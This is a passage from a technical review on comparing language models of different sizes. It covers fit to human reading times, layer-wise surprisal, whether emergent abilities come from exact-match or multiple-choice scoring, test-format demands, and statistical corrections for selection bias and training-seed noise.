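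The errors on some function words, such as "must" and "and", had a different cause. The models predicted these words about equally well, but the errors still grew with model size. Larger models have lower surprisal overall, so the regression multiplied their surprisal values by a larger number to match the reading times, which made the predicted times for these words too long.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data...*, found a simpler pattern behind these word classes. They added Pythia and two more reading datasets, and divided the words into fifths by frequency. The rarest fifth had the largest differences in surprisal between model sizes and the steepest decline in fit to reading times.

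They then followed the Pythia models through training. Model size made little difference to surprisal for the first 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens), but from step 2,000 on, the larger models predicted rare words better. The fit to human reading times improved until about step 1,000 and then declined. Oh and Schuler had found the same peak in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best...* (2023) and attributed the poor fit of large models mainly to the amount of training data. The advantage on rare words therefore seems to require both a large model and a lot of training text.

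To find out why larger models predict rare words better, Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal rose for all the models, but it rose more for the larger ones, so they had been using distant text more. The larger models still predicted better with only nine tokens, so they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation for the poor fit to human readers. They propose that reading times mostly follow simple statistics, such as how often one word comes after another, and that models move away from these statistics as they improve. One reason they give is that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which leaves little time to work out its full relation to everything before it. Across Pythia models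 and checkpoints, the closer a model's surprisal was to these two-word statistics, the better it matched the time readers first spent on a word (a correlation of 0.993 in one dataset and 0.967 in another). Their explanation is compatible with the finding about rare words, since a model that uses more context can predict many rare words that two-word statistics would miss. The evidence is correlational, and both quantities change together during training.

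### The same contrast inside the models

All of these comparisons use the probabilities that come out of the last layer. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, also examined the earlier layers of 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. They used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream after some layer and converts it directly into probabilities for the next token:

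p = softmax(LayerNorm(h)U)

Here h is the vector after the chosen layer, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. They repeated the analysis on 14 models with the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction for each layer, and got broadly similar results.

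An earlier layer usually matched human readers better than the last layer did. For the eye-tracking data from the newspaper editorials, surprisal from the second fifth of the layers improved the fit 1.7 times as much, on average, as surprisal from the last fifth. For the stories that people read by pressing a button, the ratio was 3.3. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally matched human data at least as well as smaller ones. The improvement was concentrated on long and rare words, where the final predictions of large models are too good to match human reading. Early layers were also closer to two-word statistics, as Michaelov and Levy's explanation predicts.

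There were exceptions. One task measures how long people take to choose between two possible next words, and on the stories, larger models predicted these times less well even at their best layer. The same was true of eye-tracking data in several languages other than English, though this test used multilingual models.

Picking the best layer also gives larger models an advantage, because they usually have more layers to choose from. Kuribayashi and colleagues partly address this by counting how many inner layers beat the best last-layer score in the same family. In models with at least a billion parameters, typically around 80 per cent of inner layers did. The share was lower for some Pythia models, and no inner layer of the billion-parameter Pythia beat that score on the editorials with the logit lens.

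Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, provide a better check. They used 12 newer models and eye-tracking data from people reading English as a second language, whom they divided into groups with large and small vocabularies. They chose the best layer on 11 texts and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for every text. The chosen layer beat the last layer in 21 of 24 comparisons, so the advantage of inner layers does not come only from picking the best score. But the advantage was small, and the largest improvement reduced the average error by about 2.5 per cent.

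With the chosen layers, the larger Llama 3.1 model had the lower error for both groups of readers, but among the three OLMo 2 models the smallest had the lowest error for both. The claim that larger models are at least as human-like internally is therefore less well supported than the finding that their last layer is a poor choice for measuring this.

Models of different sizes can differ in their final predictions without differing in the same way at earlier layers. A large model's final prediction can give a rare word a much higher probability than a small model's does, while one of the large model's earlier layers still gives predictions that fit human reading times well. Models can also differ internally without a matching difference in output. For example, a probe found bindings only in the larger of two Pythia models, though both made mistakes. After finding where two models' predictions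 differ in a text, the next step in explaining the difference is to find the layer at which those predictions begin to separate. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses a related measure, based on the layers at which a model's surprisal at the actual word changes, and tests it against human reading times.

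## Gaps created by the scoring rule or the test format

Comparisons on ordinary text use the models' probabilities directly. A benchmark instead presents questions in a particular format and converts each output into a score, usually right or wrong. Both the format and the scoring rule affect how far apart two models appear.

### How exact-match scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported emergent abilities come from the scoring rule. Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that a model gets each of them right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

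p^L

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). The table shows both for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Probability that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

If the rows were four models in order of size, the number of wrong tokens would fall by the same amount at each step. But on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer, two models would score near zero, one would score 11 per cent and one would score 60 per cent. These scores have a breakthroughness of 6.4, compared with 3.0 for the number of wrong tokens.

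Small tests make the jump look sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about nine times out of ten, so it would seem to lack the ability. Wide gaps between the tested model sizes, as in GPT-3, also make the jump look sharper.

Multiple-choice scoring can also turn gradual improvement into a jump, because the score for a question goes from 0 to 1 when the right option ranks above every wrong one. The average over a whole test jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size.

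The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gets 80 per cent of tokens right and all its errors fall in one fifth of its answers, 80 per cent of the answers are perfect, not the 11 per cent the formula predicts. The formula is only a rough guide to how often real models get a whole answer right.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped at the largest model. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. With a larger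 set of test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

The second test was a meta-analysis of published BIG-bench results. Under the breakthroughness formula, at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergent abilities. In Wei's hand-sorted list, two metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the BIG-bench cases: exact string match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability.

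They also rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

The third test was designed to produce jumps in the scores of image models that were improving smoothly. Small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs. Their average error fell steadily as network size increased, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a sequence correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they don't prove that scoring rules created the published jumps.

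### Objections and replies

In their survey, Berti and colleagues object, among other things, that the meta-analysis required a breakthroughness above 100. That threshold is very high, since even scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent reach only 8.5. They suggest that values between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too.

This weakens the finding about 5 of 39 metrics, but not the 92 per cent figure, which comes from the hand-sorted list. However, if BIG-bench scores most of its tasks with those two metrics, that figure would be high whether or not the metrics caused the jumps. The LaMDA evidence is also weak, because Berti and colleagues count only three rescored tasks, and one of them had shown no jump under the original metric either.

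Another objection is that the plots of GPT-3's accuracy on the larger test set use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 1 to 10 per cent looks as big as one from 10 to 100 per cent. The larger test set shows that the smaller models scored above zero, but for longer answers accuracy still rose steeply, from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent at the largest model.

Berti and colleagues also question whether token edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit, though it is off by 7,000. A model could also improve its edit distance by learning what answers look like, such as how many digits they have, without learning to add. So a smooth edit-distance curve does not show that the ability to add improved smoothly.

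Finally, some jumps seem to remain under scores that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues give four examples: modified arithmetic, the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. The evidence for the last two uses BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU can itself produce jumps, because it is zero if no sequence of four words matches. The last two examples are therefore weak evidence against their argument.

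Losses are better evidence, and they partly support both sides. Wei and colleagues examined LaMDA's loss on modified arithmetic, transliteration and unscrambling words. The loss was improving even in smaller models with error rates close to 100 per cent, so those models were learning something the usual scores missed. But the loss curve also bent at the model size where the error rate began to fall, so progress really did speed up there.

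In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, accuracy stayed at chance until the average training loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the right option, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until that point.

The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is the score of a model that ignores the question and gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). A model that starts out favouring option A can therefore improve its Brier score just by spreading its probability more evenly. This is a problem for the LaMDA test too, since a smooth Brier curve may include progress unrelated to answering the questions.

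The format may explain part of the late start on MMLU, because a model that answers with the letter of an option may first need attention heads that select the letter. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning. They suspect that MMLU is harder. They also describe the improvement after the threshold as gradual, so their results show a delayed start more clearly than a sudden leap. A delayed start is also hard to predict from the flat part of the curve.

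Other studies found abrupt changes or separate groups of models even with continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sudden changes with model size, even in the loss. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds still formed separate groups under a continuous, loss-based score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures of a small model's output, but these occurred during training, so they aren't direct evidence about the effect of model size.

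By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any of them. Pooling different models could blur jumps that happen at different sizes in different families. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. The scoring rule probably explains a good share of the published jumps, but it does not explain all of them.

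### Why the gap itself remains

Schaeffer's argument can account for the sharpness of a gain, but not for the gap between larger and smaller models. In the table above, the largest model makes a quarter as many errors as the next largest under any scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

The scoring rule affects how large the gap looks. Suppose one model gets each token right with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.99. They score 95 and 99 per cent on one-token answers, 60 and 90 per cent on ten-token answers, and 0.6 and 37 per cent on 100-token answers. A search for the largest gap in exact-match scores could therefore pick a task because of the length of its answers. It could also miss real progress between two weak models, as in the first two rows of the table.

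The right score depends on the purpose. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so exact match is a sensible measure of whether a model can supply phone numbers. Studying what changes inside the models requires a measure that also gives credit for partial progress. If the formula holds, both measures rank models in the same order, because p^L always rises with p. Multiple-choice scores can rank them differently.

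### How multiple-choice scores lose the trend

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities become a multiple-choice score. There are four stages:

1. The program takes the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written next.
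2. It converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. It divides that probability by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options' shares sum to one. This is called renormalisation.
4. It selects the option with the largest share (the argmax) and gives credit if that option is correct.

The next table follows one question with four options through these stages, using invented numbers.

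| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the correct answer | −3.91 | −2.81 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer three times the probability that the smaller one does, but it still gets the question wrong because it gives one of the wrong answers nine times the probability.

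To see how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families, including Pythia and OLMo, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and its training compute, across models of different sizes and at different points in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log probabilities. Converting these to ordinary probabilities made no difference to rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. Renormalisation reduced the share to about 40 per cent. Switching to the Brier score then changed little, but accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

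The largest loss therefore comes when the wrong options enter the calculation, before anyone marks an answer right or wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together with compute. Wei and colleagues had earlier found the same on three emergent multiple-choice tasks. This makes sense if models learn what plausible answers look like, since test writers choose plausible wrong options. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

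Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if all of it goes to one. The score can therefore change while the probability of the correct answer stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that predicting accuracy would require forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question.

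The scoring method itself causes part of the final drop, from shares to accuracy. A score that can only be 0 or 1 cannot correlate perfectly with compute. If the half of the models with the most compute answer a question correctly and the rest fail, the rank correlation is 0.87. If only the top tenth succeed, it is 0.52, even though compute still completely determines the result. Questions that only the very largest models can answer would therefore fall below the cutoff of 0.75, however reliably they separated the models.

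These results also qualify the 2023 paper, which presented continuous scores as both smooth and predictable. The Brier score is continuous, but it restores little of the lost relationship with compute. The most predictable measure is also not necessarily the best one. The log probability of the correct answer can rise because a model has learned that the answer should be the name of a chemical, without learning which chemical. Comparing the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers tests whether it has learned which one. A good compromise is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. This measure is continuous, and in the example it falls from 0.69 for the smaller model to −0.41 for the larger one, which shows that the larger model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

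### When the format is harder for small models

The test format affects what a model has to do to produce an output, while a scoring rule is applied to the output afterward. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took the idea of task demands from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or forget part of it. They made two comparisons to test whether such demands affect less capable models more.

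The first comparison was between a production condition, in which the model wrote the answer itself, and a forced-choice condition, in which the program picked the given answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Hu and Frank used number puzzles that test analogical reasoning, and trick questions that test reflective reasoning, meaning the ability to resist an obvious wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The obvious answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

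The second comparison was between asking a model for a judgement about language and measuring its probabilities directly. Grammar was tested either by asking the model which of two sentences was more correct or by checking which one it gave the higher probability. Word prediction was tested either by asking the model which word was likely to come next or by measuring the probability it gave the right word after the passage.

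One study tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, none of them instruction-tuned. Models generally did better with the easier format, but its advantage tended to shrink as they got larger. This interaction was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the easier format also revealed analogical reasoning and word prediction earlier in training.

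Reflective reasoning was unusual because larger models did not do better at it. They strongly preferred the obvious but wrong answer. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the obvious one, but they gave a much higher probability to other, stranger answers. A forced choice between the correct and the obvious answer, though less demanding, can therefore make a small model look as if it reasons well when it would never have given the correct answer by itself.

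Guessing may explain part of the difference between production and forced-choice scores. Suppose a model can solve 20 per cent of the problems and guesses between two options on the rest. It scores 20 per cent when it has to write the answer and 60 per cent when it can choose, a difference of 40 points. A model that can solve 80 per cent scores 80 and 90 per cent, a difference of 10 points. The advantage of the easier format shrinks even though both models can handle both formats. The advantage also shrinks in log odds, the scale Hu and Frank used.

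The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50 per cent in both formats, so it is better evidence that the format itself matters. However, the interaction between format and model size is less certain here than in the other two tests where it was significant. The Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance at every size when asked which sentence was correct, so the difference between formats stayed about the same within these families. Hu and Frank suspect that the small amount of training data explains Pythia's results. They also used only one wording for each question about language. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Hu and Levy that models' answers to such questions differ more from their probabilities the less the prompt resembles ordinary next-word prediction.

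### When prompting works better than probabilities

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models on emphasis. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, for example, the natural answer stresses "senator" in "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "book". The test used 282 pairs of sentences, each with eight ways of marking emphasis, such as capitals, bold and italics.

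All the models did better than chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences. For the smaller models, this worked better than asking questions, as in earlier studies. But several larger models scored higher when asked which sentence was better, and in Gemma 4 the difference was large. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 95.3 per cent with the better of two prompts. Pasternak also cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, in which prompting worked slightly better than comparing probabilities in sufficiently large models.

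Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce emphasis when nothing in the conversation calls for it, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities is less reliable. The forced-choice question includes both sentences, so the model does not have to be likely to write them. To test this explanation, he replaced the usual markers around the stressed word with random strings of symbols. Accuracy generally fell, but more for probabilities than for the forced-choice question. The question was significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5 with ordinary markers.

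The study covers only one feature of language, and some of the models differ in architecture as well as size. It still shows that probabilities are not always the least demanding test, and that the test format can widen or narrow the gap between two models. A researcher who used only probabilities would underestimate how much better the larger Gemma 4 models are at judging emphasis, and one who used only questions would underestimate the small models.

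The wording of a question also affects results. Pasternak got his worst results when he asked about one sentence at a time and requested a yes or no. But *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) tested how models work out whom a pronoun refers to, and most models behaved most like people with a yes/no prompt. Similarity to people differs from accuracy, but the contrast is a reason to try several prompts before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

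### Checking a gap before explaining it

Researchers can check for both problems without training any new models. The first step is to rescore the task with a continuous measure:

- For written answers, compare the average log probability per token of the correct answer. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from dominating.
- For multiple-choice questions, compare the log probability of the correct option with that of the strongest wrong one.
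- Work out what a model would score if it ignored the question, as Du and colleagues did for the Brier score. Pasternak checked this directly by removing the context from his test items. Some models still scored slightly above chance, so part of their success came from a bias in the sentences.

The second step is to retest both models in the least demanding format available. If the original test required a written answer, researchers can let the models choose between options instead. If it asked for a judgement, they can also compare probabilities. The least demanding format may differ between a small model and a large one, so it is best to try several formats and report all the results for both models.

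Forced-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. With m options, this is

corrected score = (score − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 60 per cent on two-option questions into 20 per cent, the share of problems that the weaker model in the earlier example could solve.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends testing claims about emergence by comparing prompts with worked examples, with only instructions, and with neither, and by checking whether the result holds for different subsets of the questions.

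A gap that nearly disappears when the format changes is still worth explaining, but the explanation should be about the format. For example, a small model may give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones but fail when asked which of two sentences is correct. It would then make more sense to look inside the larger model for whatever lets it understand and answer the question than for a grammar circuit that the small model lacks.

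## Chance, random seeds and the bias from picking the largest gaps

A gap can remain after rescoring and a change of format and still be mostly due to chance, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions and each model comes from one training run. A researcher who searches many tasks for large gaps will tend to select tasks where chance widened the gap in the larger model's favour.

### The largest gap when no gap is real

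Suppose two models guess at random on 200 tasks, each with 100 four-choice questions. Each model averages 25 per cent, with a standard error on each task of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 points. The gap between the two scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 6.1 points. On a single task chosen in advance, a gap of at least 17 points in favour of the larger model would occur about three times in a thousand. But the largest of 200 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The largest gap across the 200 tasks should therefore be about 2.75 × 6.1, or 17 points, by chance alone.

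The table gives the expected largest gap, in points, for searches of other sizes.

| Tasks searched | 100 questions per task | 1,000 questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| 2,000 | 21.0 | 6.7 |

Adding questions reduces the expected gap more than searching fewer tasks does. Using ten times as many questions cuts the gap by two thirds, while searching 10 tasks instead of 200 cuts it by less than half.

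Models tend to get the same questions right, which makes the gap between their scores less noisy than it would be if they guessed independently. Suppose that on 100 questions the larger model alone is right on 20 and the smaller model alone on 5. The gap is 15 points, and its standard error is √(20 + 5 − 15²/100), or 4.8 points. If the models scored 70 and 55 per cent and their answers were independent, it would be 6.8 points.

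Picking the top model on a leaderboard creates the same bias as picking the tasks with the largest gaps. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with scores for 173 models on 500 programming tasks. They estimated that selection had inflated the top score, a tie between two models at 79.2 per cent, by 0.9 percentage points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

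Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by drawing random samples of the test items and ranking the models again on each sample. They record how far the top model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set, then scale down the average difference because the samples are smaller. Researchers looking for tasks that separate larger and smaller models could adapt this method by resampling the questions within each task, picking the task with the largest gap, and recording how far that gap exceeds the same task's gap on all its questions.

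### How much of a selected gap is real

Most searches cover tasks with real gaps of various sizes. Suppose the true gaps average 5 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 6. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate for a task is

estimated true gap = m + (observed gap − m) × s² / (s² + n²)

where m is the average gap, s the standard deviation of the true gaps and n that of the noise. Here the fraction is 25/61, or 0.41. An observed gap of 25 points lies 20 above the average, and 41 per cent of 20 is about 8, so the true gap is probably about 13. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. With ten times as many questions, the noise would fall to 1.9 points and the estimate would rise to about 22.

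A researcher can estimate s from the observed gaps. Their variance is s² + n², and n² follows from the number of questions, so subtracting n² leaves s².

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best of K noisy measurements overstates the truth on average. Apart from a term that is zero on fresh data, the overstatement is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, h² is the share of their variance that is real, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 200 tasks with the values above, this is 0.59 × 7.8 × 2.75, or about 12.7 points. The winning task would show a gap of about 26 points and have a true gap of about 14.

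Shrinkage can also correct too much. If most tasks have almost no gap and a few have enormous ones, a normal distribution describes the gaps poorly, and the formula will pull the few real cases too far towards the average. The copying task is one of these cases, since a model either learns to copy or does not. Shrinkage is therefore useful as a warning about a list of large gaps, but finding out which ones are real requires a new measurement.

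### Luck in the training run

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the noise from the choice of questions, but not the noise from chance in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. On a benchmark of about 1,000 questions, the choice of questions would produce an error of about ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

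Seeds also matter when models train from scratch. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Substantial differences remained when the data order was the same and only the starting parameters varied. Accuracy was relatively stable on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings.

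An average over many benchmarks can hide this variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether an initial phase of training on artificial sequences helps. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model without this phase had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 per cent, but their scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP spanned 1.6 points. Adding the phase raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points, while its effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with a single seed could therefore have concluded that the method harmed grammar or that it helped.

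The noise also depends on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, while those of the smaller models never did. Predictions for rare words and for content words, such as nouns, converged less reliably than those for common words and function words. Larger models also have their greatest advantage on rare words, so establishing a gap on a rare word requires more than one training run of the small model.

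### Counting the questions on which larger models do worse

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate real gaps between model sizes on individual questions from training noise. They trained ten models from scratch, each with a different seed, for each of five sizes of BERT, from MINI (4 layers) to LARGE (24 layers). They then fine-tuned each model five times on each test, which gave 50 runs per size and test. Most of their analysis uses MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

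Comparing single runs is nearly useless for individual questions. In one comparison, LARGE was wrong and BASE (12 layers) right on 4.5 per cent of the questions, while the reverse was true on 7 per cent. But two BASE models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8 per cent of the questions, even though their overall accuracies differed by 0.1 points. Changing the pretraining seed as well altered about another 2 per cent of the answers.

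Zhong and colleagues therefore defined a model size's accuracy on a question as the share of all possible training runs whose model would answer it correctly. They wanted to count the questions on which this accuracy falls as models get larger. Even with 50 runs per size, some questions would show a fall by chance, so they had to estimate how many.

Their solution was to mix the sizes. They put five of the larger pretrained models and five of the smaller ones in group A, and the other ten in group B. The groups have the same composition, so any difference between them is noise. For a threshold t, such as −0.4, they counted the questions on which the larger models' accuracy minus the smaller models' was at or below t. They then counted the questions on which group A's accuracy minus group B's was at or below t. Their theorem is that, on average,

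share of questions with a real fall ≥ observed share(t) − mixed share(t)

The proof considers each question separately. If the larger models really are worse on a question, counting it is correct. If they are equally good or better, the mixed comparison is at least as likely to show a fall as the real one, because it swaps half of the larger models' runs with runs from the smaller models. On average, the mixed count is therefore at least as large as the number of false cases in the observed count.

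Suppose larger models answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time and smaller ones 60 per cent, with two runs of each. The probability that both larger runs fail and both smaller runs succeed is 0.2² × 0.6², or 1.4 per cent. In the mixed comparison, where each group has one larger and one smaller run, the probability that both runs in group A fail and both in group B succeed is (0.2 × 0.4) × (0.8 × 0.6), or 3.8 per cent. The mixed groups overestimate the false cases, so the final estimate is conservative.

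The table shows the results for MINI and LARGE on MNLI.

| Threshold | Observed share | Mixed share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| −0.9 | 0.91% | practically 0 | 0.91% |
| −1.0 | 0.48% | practically 0 | 0.48% |

The inequality holds at every threshold, so the estimate uses the largest difference. LARGE is worse than MINI on at least about 4 per cent of the questions, although its overall accuracy is about 10 points higher. Across the three tests, this minimum share was between 1 and 4 per cent.

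Picking the best threshold introduces a small selection bias. Zhong and colleagues estimated its effect by choosing a threshold on one resampled set of models and applying it to another. For MINI and LARGE on MNLI, the bias inflated the result by about 10 per cent of its value, so correcting for it would reduce 3.9 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

The 50 runs per size were not independent, because each set of five was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and shared the chance effects of its pretraining. Treating all 50 as independent gave 6 per cent. Combining each set of five into one prediction left ten independent results per size, which gave the figure of 4 per cent.

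A standard alternative is to test each question separately and then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which flags as many questions as it can while limiting the expected share of false positives. With ten pretrained models per size, this procedure found a fall in accuracy on only 1.9 per cent of the questions. With two per size it found none, while the mixed groups still gave 1.9 per cent. Two runs per size are too few to single out any one question, because both smaller models would beat both larger ones by chance 1 time in 6. Mixing the sizes works better because it combines weak evidence from thousands of questions.

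The questions on which LARGE did worse were more likely to have faulty labels. Zhong and colleagues checked questions by hand without knowing which group they came from. On MNLI, they judged 66 per cent of the labels correct for the questions with the most extreme falls in accuracy, and 86 per cent for the rest. Faulty labels did not account for all the falls, but the researchers saw no pattern in the correctly labelled questions.

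The same method can estimate how often the larger model is better, which is what matters for finding separating tasks. If the 50 runs are treated as independent, LARGE was better than MINI on at least 21 per cent of the questions. BERT models are small and fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so these percentages may not hold for other models. But the calculation applies to any two model sizes with a few independent training runs each.

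### When training runs fall into two groups

An average over training runs is most informative when the runs cluster around it. Zhao and colleagues found that on some tasks the runs fall into two separate groups, one that succeeds and one that fails. They trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the counting task, a model received two numbers and had to write out every number from one to the other. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60 in the test. In the addition task, it trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and had to add 40-digit numbers in the test. For each model size, they did 250 runs for counting and 200 for addition.

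They then drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one run at each size and the same seed number throughout. On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most sudden jump, as measured by breakthroughness, and seed 205 gave the smoothest rise. These are extremes picked from 250, but they show that the same task, data and settings can produce both. The same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes, so each point on a curve is a separate draw. The curve jumps when the draws move from the failing group to the successful one, and rises smoothly when they stay in a group whose scores gradually improve.

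On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score rose gradually. The share of runs that succeeded and the average score among those runs also rose mostly gradually. The main exception was at three layers, where successful runs suddenly appeared, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. One-layer models on the counting task show such a limit more clearly. They counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but failed on longer sequences in every run, however wide the network was.

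When scores fall into two groups, comparing one run of each model can be misleading. Suppose that successful runs score 95 per cent and failed runs score 5 per cent, and that the smaller model succeeds in 30 per cent of runs and the larger model in 60 per cent. The average gap is 27 points, but no single pair of runs will show it. The larger model will be 90 points ahead in 42 per cent of pairs, the two will tie in 46 per cent, and the smaller model will be 90 points ahead in 12 per cent. A search for large gaps will pick the task when the larger model happens to be 90 points ahead, and will report a gap more than three times the average.

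Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any single answer token, averaged over the test. This measure changes continuously with the model's predictions, and the runs still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

Average accuracy can also fall with size for the same reason. On the counting task, it fell over part of the range as the network got wider because fewer runs succeeded, although the average among successful runs kept rising.

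### Evidence from larger models

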